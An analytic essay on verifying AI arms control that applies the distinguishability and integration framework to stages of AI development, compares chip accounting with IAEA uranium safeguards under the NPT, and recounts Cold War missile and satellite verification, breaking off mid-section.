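# Verifying AI Arms Control: Telling Military from Civilian AI at Each Stage of Development

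## Distinguishability, integration and the stages of AI development

An arms control agreement between states limits the making, holding or use of weapons, or of what goes into them. The parties need verification, meaning that each gathers and judges evidence on whether the others are complying. Verification is fairly easy for some weapons. A battleship has large-calibre guns and heavy armour that no merchant ship carries, and a foreign intelligence service can recognise one while it is still under construction. Verification is harder for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train and run AI in data centres, large buildings full of computer chips that look much the same from outside whether a bank or an army is using the chips. A government that wants to limit its rival's military AI but not its civilian AI needs some other way to tell the two apart.

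A state verifying an AI arms control agreement could watch the chips and data that go into a model, test the finished model, study the products and weapons that contain it, or observe what the other side's forces do with them. Verification may be less difficult at some of these four points than at others, and an agreement could focus on the point where it is least difficult.

### Offence and defence, military and civilian

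The older literature on arms control started from a different distinction, between attack and defence. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) described how states that want only to keep what they have can still drift into an arms race. No higher authority protects them, so each arms itself. The security dilemma is that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. Jervis argued that a visible difference between offensive and defensive forces "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, they get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive arms, and they have an obvious treaty to sign, a ban on those arms. However, it is hard to tell offensive weapons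 from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, remarked that the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis thought that too pessimistic, since a fixed fortress cannot invade anyone, but he admitted that a great many weapons can be used for either purpose. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

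The distinction between offensive and defensive capabilities fails earlier for AI, because a state has to know whether a capability is military before it can ask whether the military means to attack with it. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) asks whether a state should read another state's computing resources as offensive or defensive. The question has no sensible answer, because the chips may have nothing to do with the armed forces. Jervis made a similar point in passing when he wrote that governments were more alarmed by a rival's new transport links if these had no commercial value, since then only soldiers could want them.

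### What makes a technology hard to control

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) base a theory of arms control on two ways in which dual-use technologies differ, which they call distinguishability and integration. Dual use alone cannot explain why some negotiations succeed and others fail, because nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, and every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least a little civilian value.

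Distinguishability is how easily an outside state can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It has four attributes. The most obvious is physical properties. A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and material, while some biological warfare agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses. The second attribute is the development pathway. An outside state learns little from seeing a factory if the same equipment and methods produce both the civilian and the military version. Switching between the two is harder when their pathways diverge. The third attribute is deployment patterns, meaning where and how armed forces station and use the technology, compared with civilians. Disguise is possible but has drawbacks; a navy could once make a metal warship pass for a merchant vessel, but only with changes that made it a worse warship. The last attribute is conversion speed,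 or how fast a state can turn a civilian capability into a military one. Slow conversion gives rivals more time to notice.

Low distinguishability creates a detection problem. A state can hide a forbidden programme inside a permitted one, so other states need more information to notice a violation. They can spend more on national technical means, which are their own satellites and other sensors and require no help from the monitored state. Or they can ask for on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the facilities that the agreement covers. How much those visits would harm the host depends on a separate factor, integration.

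Integration is the breadth and depth of a technology's use across the armed forces and the civilian economy. To assess it, Vaynman and Volpe borrow two attributes from economists who study general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine. The first, pervasiveness, is the range of jobs a technology does. Ships do many jobs for navies and merchants, whereas long-range rockets do little besides launch satellites and deliver warheads. The second, marginal cost, is the price of one more unit. As that price falls, people put the technology to new uses. Small drones spread through armies and industries after commercial competition made them cheap, while nuclear weapons and power stations stayed expensive and remained separate from other military and civilian activity. A technology's integration can differ between the military and civilian sectors. Armies use artillery widely, but it has hardly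 any civilian use beyond avalanche control. Chemical weapons are confined to a few specialised units, even though the chemical industry supplies most of the economy.

Integration matters because it worsens the disclosure problem, the risk that inspection reveals secrets beyond the agreement. States that comply face this risk as much as states that cheat. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones and open their civilian drone factories to each other's inspectors. The inspectors may discover weaknesses that the drones made there share with military drones outside the agreement. They will learn where the host could build more drones in a war, which would help an enemy choose targets. They may also learn the design of a commercial power system.

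Putting the two properties together gives four predictions.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Best prospects: few detection or disclosure problems | Modest prospects: a severe but manageable disclosure problem, so states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| Low distinguishability | Modest prospects: a severe but often surmountable detection problem, so states accept intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | Dead zone: both problems are severe and agreements fail |

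In the dead zone, states cannot detect cheating without intrusive inspections, but those inspections are too dangerous to allow. Vaynman and Volpe hold other things equal in their predictions and do not claim that technology determines the outcome. The balance of power or domestic politics can derail negotiations even over a weapon that would be easy to count.

### Twenty-four technologies, twenty-nine episodes

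To test the theory, they examined every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or as a platform for carrying weapons, 24 by their count. Five of these (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology) changed so much over time that each appears twice, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they followed a codebook, scored every attribute from the historical record, weighed the attributes against each other and settled on "high" or "low".

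Air defence illustrates the method. The related civilian technologies are air-traffic radar and the small rockets that scientists launch to take measurements. Unlike these, military systems include interceptor missiles. They also need more precision than air-traffic control does, so manufacturers develop them separately. Armies station them alongside command posts and early-warning systems, and converting civilian versions is slow because the military requirements are so demanding. All four attributes therefore indicate high distinguishability. In cases where the attributes conflict, the score depends on a judgement about which one matters most.

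Only two episodes combine high distinguishability with low integration, and both led to agreements: long-range rockets after 1970 and satellites up to 1970.

Sixteen technologies combine high distinguishability with high integration. They include most conventional weapons, such as the battleship. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of the great navies without providing for inspections, because intelligence services could tell what a shipyard was building from the guns, the armour and the method of construction. For eight of the sixteen, states agreed to limits without any cooperative monitoring. Where states did need inspectors, they restricted their access. The Korean armistice, for instance, let inspection teams count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

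Six episodes combine low distinguishability with low integration, and their results are mixed. Talks on rockets failed in the 1960s, and states reached no agreement on early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. They did reach agreements on chemical weapons, early biological weapons and nuclear material, either by accepting inspectors or by banning only what everyone could see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield.

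The remaining five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States have repeatedly tried to agree on limits in this group and have almost always failed. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe count as support for their theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed. This is a little generous, since the theory predicted no agreement and states reached one, even if it was weak.

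The record fits the theory reasonably well, but the count of 29 episodes overstates the evidence. The paper itself classifies five of them as neutral: early firearms and hypersonic vehicles because states had other reasons not to want limits, and airships, railcars and torpedoes because victors imposed the limits on a defeated enemy. The evidence for the dead zone, the part that matters for AI, consists of five episodes, and the paper's main account covers only one of them, space technology, in detail.

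### The verdict on AI, and what lies behind it

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but in their conclusion Vaynman and Volpe place it in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to meet insurmountable obstacles. They argue that military AI systems will probably look like peaceful ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in source code. An inspector would therefore need access to a system's inner workings. But the same kind of AI will also be used in many other weapons and commercial products, so they expect states to refuse access for fear of what else it might reveal. Other writers had attributed the difficulty to uncertainty about what AI will be useful for, but on this account the obstacle would remain after that uncertainty was resolved. The only alternative Vaynman and Volpe suggest is for states to regulate behaviour rather than capabilities.

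This is a forecast that goes beyond their data. Their rules admit only technologies that can themselves be weapons or weapon platforms. The rules exclude components, such as chips; technologies that enable or enhance weapons, such as electricity and satellite navigation; technologies used only for support and logistics, such as the telegraph; and the means of production, among which they count high-performance computers. AI belongs with the excluded technologies at least as much as with the 24, and they themselves call it an "enabling" technology.

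Vaynman and Volpe do not count the excluded technologies as evidence, although these cases seem to support the verdict on AI rather strongly. In an appendix, they run a quick check on twelve of them and find that ten, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, have low distinguishability and high integration. No agreement limits any of them. But states never had much reason to want limits on electricity or engines, since both sides gain from developing them. We therefore can't infer from the lack of a treaty that one would have been impossible to verify.

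The same reasoning applies to AI, and it makes the verdict less certain than it sounds. If states have as little to gain from limiting AI as from limiting electricity, they will not reach an agreement, for reasons unrelated to distinguishability. If they have a good deal to gain, AI is closer to anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers tried more than once to limit. The logic of the two problems should then apply, but no tested case of an enabling technology supports it.

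The closest thing to such a case, mentioned briefly in the appendix, is the Allied inspection of German factories after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production in Germany, and Allied inspectors had some 7,000 factories to watch. They were told to separate machinery for general use from machinery "especially intended" for war material, but often could not, because many of the machines served both purposes. One firm managed to make artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors resorted to repeated surprise visits, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war. Machine tools in the 1920s played roughly the role that chips play now, as general equipment a country could use to make almost anything, but two undefeated powers are unlikely to accept such visits from each other.

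In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the two authors again placed AI in the dead zone. By then they were comparing it to the internal combustion engine and digital computing, technologies that change nearly every kind of weapon without being weapons themselves. The comparison seems right, but it puts AI in the class of technologies that their data set leaves out. It also led them to a new question, whether AI makes the weapons that contain it easier or harder to tell from civilian goods. They think the answer varies and that governments can influence it.

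### Four stages in the life of a model

Hickey accepts both properties and agrees that AI is highly integrated, but he assesses each stage of development separately instead of scoring the technology as a whole. He argues that integration matters mostly at deployment, while distinguishability varies considerably across the stages before it. States might therefore cooperate at one stage and compete at another. They already do this with nuclear weapons, cooperating to track bomb material while competing over the deployment of bombs.

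A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and that people can use for many tasks. It consists of numbers called weights. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of data, much of it from the internet, and train it on a task such as predicting the next word of a sentence. The computation repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The whole computation is called a training run. It takes a great deal of compute, which means both the computing work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the chips that do it. The resulting weights fit into a fairly small file, and whoever holds the file can copy and alter the model.

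The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further, much cheaper training that adapts the model to a task. Hickey gives the example of a model that has learned to recognise objects in general during pre-training. After fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, it might detect the movements of an adversary's missiles. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers.

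Hickey sorts all this into four factors: the inputs, the trained model's capabilities, the systems people build around the model, and deployment. He rates most of the parts for distinguishability, but for the trained model and deployment he gives only a direction of change.

| Factor | Component | Distinguishability, according to Hickey |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| | Algorithms | Very low |
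| | Compute | Low to medium |
| Trained model | Generality and specialist knowledge | Falls as the model improves |
| | Uncertainty about capabilities | Falls as uncertainty grows |
| Systems | Hardware | High |
| | Software | Medium |
| | Information environment | Medium |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises as civilian and military versions diverge |
| | Spillover from civilian to military use | Falls as spillover grows |

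The inputs to AI development are hard to classify as military or civilian because they are useful for almost anything. The same chips can run climate models and simulations for war planners. Compute is slightly easier to classify than data and algorithms because it is physical and a rival can track it.

Trained models are hard to classify as military or civilian because they can have many uses. The more a model can do, the harder it is to infer from its abilities what its owner wants it for. A model for medical diagnosis, for example, could also help army medics sort the wounded. Rivals are also unsure what a model can do. Engineers can state a missile's range, but developers discover much of what a model can do only by testing it, and armed forces mostly test in secret.

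Hickey uses "system" to mean the model together with its interface, its data feeds and any equipment it controls. Software gets a medium rating because a customer-service chatbot needs little change to serve in military communications. Military hardware gets the only "high" in the table because it is specialised and costly to repurpose, and other states can often watch how an army tests and stations it. Recognising a launcher or an aircraft, however, does not reveal which model is running inside it. Hickey acknowledges that inspectors would find it difficult to confirm that a weapon uses a particular model, because software is so easy to change. The high rating therefore supports limits on weapons that carry AI, but does little to support limits on AI itself.

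For deployment, Hickey offers something close to a measure of distinguishability. Suppose civilian models improve by x per cent and military capability rises by y per cent as a result. If y/x is close to 1, military capability rises almost as much as civilian models improve, and distinguishability is low. In 2024 he judged the ratio to be low, because the models of the time were not reliable enough for most military work. The ratio is useful, but it measures the military value of a civilian advance, not what a rival can see. Two states might have equally strong spillover, but one might still keep its military models on separate, recognisable machines. The ratio does help explain why a rival might find a purely civilian programme alarming.

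These ratings are less well supported than the scores for the 24 weapon technologies. Hickey gives reasons for each rating, but he has no codebook and no set of past cases to check them against. He concludes that limits on weapon platforms are more workable than limits on models. This may well be correct, but it is also the conclusion that would least trouble a model developer such as OpenAI, where he was working when he wrote the paper.

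His claim that integration matters mostly at deployment is also open to doubt. According to a War on the Rocks commentary on AI verification, which draws on earlier work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, transparency and security conflict most in facilities where forbidden and permitted activities take place side by side. A large data centre can easily be such a facility. An inspector checking one training run there could learn about other work on the same chips, so the disclosure problem may begin at the inputs, long before deployment.

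Hickey concedes that his four factors are not separate stages in practice. They often run in parallel, and developers commonly keep fine-tuning a model after releasing it. An inspector who finds nothing military in a trained model has therefore checked only one version. Its owner can make another by fine-tuning it on military data, at a small fraction of the original cost.

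## Nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States have controlled a dual-use input before. A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or the explosive core of a bomb. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets countries without nuclear weapons run such plants if international inspectors can check what happens to the uranium. Of existing agreements, the NPT most resembles a limit on AI chips.

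The treaty's inspectors concentrate on nuclear material because the later stages of building a weapon are hard to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that a state can assemble a weapon in small or scattered laboratories, whereas producing the material takes large plants or gives off detectable traces. Producing the material is also the hardest step. Designing and assembling a bomb is fairly simple by comparison, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

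### How far reactor fuel is from a bomb

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only 0.711 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for weapons. In a modern plant, centrifuges spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. Each centrifuge separates the two isotopes only a little, so operators connect many of them.

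Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). These are not units of energy, as SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* explains. They express how much work it takes to split a quantity of uranium, the feed, into an enriched product and a depleted remainder known as tails. The idea goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*, worked out how to rate a separating machine independently of the mixture inside it. The formula is

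W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) · ln((1 − x)/x).

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in one of them. No uranium disappears in the process, so the masses must balance, and the feed needed for each kilogram of product is F/P = (x_P − x_T)/(x_F − x_T). Energy Education's *Separative work unit* also gives this formula.

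Suppose that the feed is natural uranium, the tails contain 0.3 per cent uranium-235, the reactor fuel contains 4.5 per cent and the plant loses nothing. One kilogram of 90 per cent uranium then requires 218 kilograms of natural uranium, and the formula gives

W = 1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU.

The plant could also stop at reactor fuel and enrich it further later. It would need 21.4 kilograms of fuel to make the same kilogram of bomb material. At 6.23 SWU per kilogram, producing that fuel takes 133 SWU, or 69 per cent of the total needed for the bomb material.

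| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4.5% (reactor fuel) | 21.4 kg | 133 SWU | 69% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 90% (bomb material) | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 4.5 per cent takes more than twice as much work as enriching it from 4.5 to 90 per cent. As the second column shows, the plant has removed nine-tenths of the starting material by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade, so there is far less left to process. The figure for reactor fuel agrees with a worked example in *Separative Work Units (SWUs)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Citizendium. The entry's figures for bomb material imply about 230 SWU per kilogram rather than 193, which is roughly what the formula gives if the tails contain only 0.2 per cent uranium-235.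 The share of the work already done at reactor grade hardly changes, at 71 per cent. It rises to 76 per cent if the plant keeps to 0.3 per cent but, when enriching the reactor fuel further, strips it only to the natural concentration and recycles what remains.

The same numbers determine how quickly a civilian enrichment plant could produce material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, estimates that one bomb requires about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or just under 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment. Citizendium estimates that enriching the fuel for one large power station takes about 120,000 SWU a year. An enrichment plant with that capacity could produce the material for one bomb in 16 days from natural uranium, five days from reactor fuel, or about a day and a half from uranium at 20 per cent.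 Starting from reactor fuel, it would need about 600 kilograms, while the power station uses about 25 tonnes of slightly less enriched fuel each year.

These times are too short because they leave out rearranging the centrifuges, which operators would have to do first. But they explain why the US State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would also be the closest to a bomb. A country can do most of the work openly, for a legitimate reason, and do only the last and shortest part in secret.

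### How IAEA safeguards work

Under the NPT, five states may keep their nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under these safeguards, the agency uses accounting and inspections to check that all nuclear material in the country stays in peaceful use. In 2022, the agency's budget for verification worldwide was about $150 million.

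The state first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, except mines, mills and certain waste sites, and how much each one holds. It also supplies building plans, which inspectors compare with the actual buildings during and after construction to make sure the layout does not make cheating easy. Baker argues that even false declarations are useful, because a detailed lie gives inspectors more to disprove. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

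Material accounting follows the declaration. Operators divide each plant into areas and record what enters, what leaves and what remains. Uranium does not vanish, so if the stocks and flows don't balance to within measurement error, some of it has probably gone elsewhere.

Measuring everything again at every visit would be expensive, and in highly radioactive areas it would be dangerous. The IAEA therefore puts tamper-evident seals on containers and installs its own video cameras. If the seals are intact and the recordings show that nobody has touched the material, the previous measurement still holds.

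Inspectors count items, weigh them, use radiation detectors and take samples for laboratory analysis. A state could divert material by emptying a few containers or by taking a little from many. Quick, rough measurements of many containers will reveal the emptied ones, and precise measurements of a random sample will reveal small losses spread across many containers. The sample can be small even when the store is large. If one container in ten is short, 22 chosen at random will include at least one of the short ones nine times out of ten. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent.

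The agency also had to decide how much missing material matters. Its threshold is the "significant quantity", an estimate of what a state needs for a single weapon. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The agency also sets timeliness goals, which aim for inspectors to notice a diversion before the state could finish a bomb. They therefore check material every one, three or twelve months, depending on its type.

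Critics consider both standards too lax. They say that a weapon might need only an eighth to a half of a significant quantity, and that enrichment has become much faster since the IAEA set the intervals. The calculation above supports the second point, since even the shortest interval is six times the five days that a mid-sized plant would need to turn fuel into bomb material. The IAEA has partly made up for this with short-notice visits to enrichment plants.

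When the agency finds a discrepancy, it first asks the state for an explanation. It can then repeat the measurements or request a special inspection with wider access, and in serious cases it reports the matter to the United Nations Security Council. In principle, it can report a state because it cannot verify compliance, without proving that a weapons programme exists, but in practice it tends to wait for clear evidence. The NPT sets no penalties, so other governments decide how to respond.

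### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The safeguards system has a good record at declared facilities. Baker found no case in which a state diverted a significant quantity from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted a bomb generally built secret nuclear facilities instead. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all did this while inspectors were checking their declared ones.

Iraq came closest to succeeding. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with exceptional powers from the Security Council discovered a large nuclear weapons programme, part of it in buildings next to those the IAEA had been visiting. According to Allison and Herzog, the agency had largely missed it because Iraq used undeclared sites and bought equipment abroad. Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards, but allied bombing happened to destroy other equipment the plan required,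 so nobody knows whether inspectors would have noticed in time.

The diplomats who drafted the agreements around 1970 left this gap deliberately. They expected national intelligence services to find secret plants and report them. They also thought that few countries could build a complete fuel cycle alone, and that no government would let inspectors search wherever they liked. The first assumption failed in Iraq, and the other two became less true with time.

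In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which supplements the first agreement. A state that accepts it also reports its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, fuel-cycle research and the other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, by wiping surfaces with a cloth and examining the dust for uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, and by 2023 over half of the NPT members without nuclear weapons had adopted it.

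The protocol lets inspectors look in more places, but they still need to know where to look. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating undeclared facilities mainly after tips from foreign intelligence services, and in Syria only after Israel had bombed the suspected reactor. Baker reports no known major failure in a country with an Additional Protocol in force. This is limited evidence that the protocol works, because he also finds that only one country, Iran, appears to have pursued a weapon while a protocol was in force. In 2021, the IAEA had still not ruled out undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements.

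### Why states let the inspectors in

Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not widely integrated into either armed forces or civilian economies. According to Vaynman and Volpe, this combination explains why so many governments accepted such intrusive inspections. Armed forces use nuclear weapons almost entirely for deterrence, civilians use reactors mostly to generate electricity, and both keep their nuclear sites apart from other facilities for safety and security. An inspector in a centrifuge plant can therefore learn a good deal about the centrifuges but almost nothing about the host's other military capabilities, such as its air force. That knowledge could help an enemy bomb the nuclear plants, but it would be of little use for the rest of a war plan.

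Their main evidence comes from West Germany, which played a large part in negotiating the inspection rules. In private discussions with the United States in 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage against Western nuclear companies. They mentioned no security risk outside the civil nuclear programme. They even saw an advantage in openness, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack once it could verify that West Germany was not building a bomb.

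This fits the theory well, but it is one country's record, and the argument relies partly on what officials left out. West Germany also depended on American protection, and its diplomats may have chosen their objections with that in mind.

Other scholars attribute the outcome to power. In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, so they wrote the treaty together and pressed weaker countries to join. A milder version emphasises the concessions those countries won in return. Vaynman and Volpe answer that neither version explains why a workable bargain was possible.

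The two explanations are compatible. Superpower pressure explains who has to accept inspections, since the treaty imposes them only on countries without nuclear weapons. Low integration helps explain why those countries found inspections tolerable. Many of the complaints that Baker collected from the negotiations were commercial. Japan pressed for strict confidentiality rules, and the big uranium producers opposed inspection of their mines. Many governments feared that their nuclear industries would fall behind, and they relaxed only when the nuclear powers volunteered to open their own commercial plants to inspection. Countries also objected on grounds of national sovereignty, as they presumably would with any technology.

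An agreement on AI between the United States and China would lack that pressure, because neither country can impose inspectors on the other. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. An AI agreement might lack that basis, because a government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has much less reason to accept limits.

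### Uranium and AI chips compared

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, is more hopeful. He considers rules for training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, and imagines an agency that accounts for chips as the IAEA does for uranium. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and its owner would report where it was. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, ask to see the chips and check that nobody had tampered with them. Mechanisms built into the chips would help verify what the owner had used them for.

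He concludes that most foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control, given two preparations. Engineers would need to find affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and governments should start early with a limited system that they can expand, as they did with the IAEA's. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors. They extended to all declared facilities in the following decade, and to undeclared ones after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. The agency quickly made the improvements it could adopt by majority vote, but those that each country had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

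The NPT is unlikely to be the starting point for AI arms control. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document at their 2026 review conference, and that negotiators had removed every reference to AI from the draft. It also argues more generally that AI fits poorly with treaties designed for things states can define and count. Chips are the part of AI that states can count, so this objection only partly applies to Baker's proposal. The rest of the comparison depends on how closely a chip resembles a kilogram of uranium.

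Chips are easier to verify than uranium in one respect, because a few companies dominate the production of the most advanced chips, while uranium mines and processing plants are spread over many countries. A forbidden training run would also take thousands of chips, which suits random sampling. If a tenth of the chips that a large data centre reports are somewhere else, the same sample of 22 would probably reveal that some are missing.

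AI chips are harder to trace than uranium. Uranium is radioactive, and enriching it scatters particles that remain after the equipment is removed. IAEA inspectors who sampled three suspected sites in Iran found processed uranium at all of them. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, and inspectors who arrive after a chip has been moved will find an empty rack. An agency would have to rely on identifiers, cameras, seals and monitoring of chip factories, including what they buy and ship. These methods work for chips already in the agency's accounts. For other chips, the agency would face the IAEA's problem in Iraq, made worse by the chips sold before the accounts began. Large data centres need a lot of power and cooling, which intelligence services can look for.

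Uranium also has a measurable military grade. A laboratory can determine the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and a reading of 90 per cent leaves few peaceful explanations apart from some research reactors and ship propulsion. No comparable measurement can identify a chip as military. A treaty could instead limit the compute used in a single training run, but more compute improves a model's general capability, which civilian customers also want. The relation between compute and capability also changes over time. Daley notes that better algorithms achieve more with the same compute, and that models that reason for longer during inference can gain new abilities without another training run.

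For the same reason, a general-purpose AI model can be converted to military use faster than reactor fuel can. A country with reactor fuel still has almost a third of the work to do before it has bomb material, and it needs an enrichment plant. Once a country has a finished general-purpose model, it has done nearly all the computing, and the remaining fine-tuning takes few chips and would fall below almost any threshold.

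AI is also less isolated from a country's other activities than nuclear material is, and in Vaynman and Volpe's account, the isolation of nuclear programmes made inspections acceptable. Daley warns that monitors in a data centre with both civilian and military users could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national security work. Baker replies that states have let inspectors and cameras come close to secrets before, including centrifuge designs, as long as they took precautions. But centrifuge designs belong to the nuclear programme that the inspectors had come to check, whereas the secrets in a data centre may concern anything the country does with computers. Baker's case therefore depends on inspection methods that reveal only whether the owner has complied, and he acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers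 no model for them.

The last difference is that model weights, which the chips produce, can be copied. Material accounting works because uranium moved to one place is missing from another. The same is true of chips, but someone can copy model weights in full without removing anything from the data centre, so counting the chips would not reveal the copying. The timeliness goal therefore has to be stricter than for uranium. Daley observes that if an agency discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, its information comes too late to serve as a warning.

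Copying models also makes it harder to undo a violation. South Africa voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons programme and let the IAEA examine what it had done. Inspectors could compare the remaining uranium with the production records. A government that deletes a forbidden model has no comparable way to prove that it kept no copy.

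## Missiles and satellites from 1964 to the INF Treaty

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons have relied on the same plants and materials since the 1950s, so distinguishability has stayed low. For rockets and satellites, it changed during the Cold War. Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from the rockets that launch satellites, and over the same years the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in limiting missiles after earlier failures. Satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons in that period, and the two countries failed to limit weapons in space after earlier success. Because the two rivals were the same throughout, these cases are a better test of distinguishability than a comparison of unrelated technologies.

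### The missile freeze of 1964

In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed to a disarmament conference in Geneva that the two superpowers freeze their bombers, missiles and missile defences at existing levels. In a later message, published by The American Presidency Project, he also offered to explore significant reductions if the talks made progress.

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, which the Americans called the SS-6, made its first successful long-range test flight in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, two months later. With an extra upper stage, it went on to launch every Vostok spacecraft, as well as spy satellites, scientific satellites and Moon probes, according to a US Defense Intelligence Agency fact book. The United States also launched astronauts on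 modified Atlas missiles. American analysts noted in 1973, in The Black Vault's *National Intelligence Estimate*, that reusing missiles kept costs down and made success likely.

*U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program* (Richelson, 2015) collects the National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet space activity, which are joint assessments by the American intelligence agencies. By the first estimate, in December 1962, the agencies had identified the main Soviet space facilities. But the analysts wrote that the military and civilian programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities", so finding a rocket on its pad did not show whether its purpose was military or civilian.

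The American plan for verifying the freeze therefore covered civilian space rockets too. Each country would declare every factory that made missiles or space rockets and give notice of its production plans and launches. Inspectors would look at each vehicle before launch. Each country could build as many space rockets as it liked, but it would have to explain the purpose of each one, so that it could not stockpile them and later turn them into missiles.

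In July 1964, a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress because the Russians still would not accept the proposal (Hansard, 1964). The Americans also had doubts. Vaynman and Volpe found a memorandum from the same month with a warning that inspecting re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, might reveal sensitive facts about American warheads. Officials privately decided that inspections of the factories were not in the national interest. Long-range rockets had few uses at the time, so their integration was low, but the disclosure problem still arose because the weapons themselves contained secrets.

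### Why SALT needed no inspectors

By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had become quite different. Space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier loads. They stood on open pads at well-known sites, surrounded by towers and fuelling equipment. Crews spent days preparing them and often waited for good weather. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so armed forces put them in hardened underground silos at remote sites and later also on mobile launchers. A 1971 National Intelligence Estimate separated the two Soviet programmes with little difficulty, explaining that more complicated space missions had required new boosters and launch facilities, separate from those of the missile force.

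One of the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), reached in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States no longer demanded inspections. Each side relied on its own satellites and other national technical means, and both promised not to interfere with the other's. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this change mainly to the visible separation of missiles from space rockets. Others credit better satellites or the fact that the two sides now had roughly equal nuclear forces.

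Satellites mattered because analysts had to see a silo to recognize it, but they had already been finding missile bases for years. American analysts reported the first positive identification in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). An estimate from late 1963, also published by the State Department, put the number of known complexes at 18, with about 220 launchers finished or under construction. Of the 105 to 120 launchers already operational, only about 20 were hardened silos.

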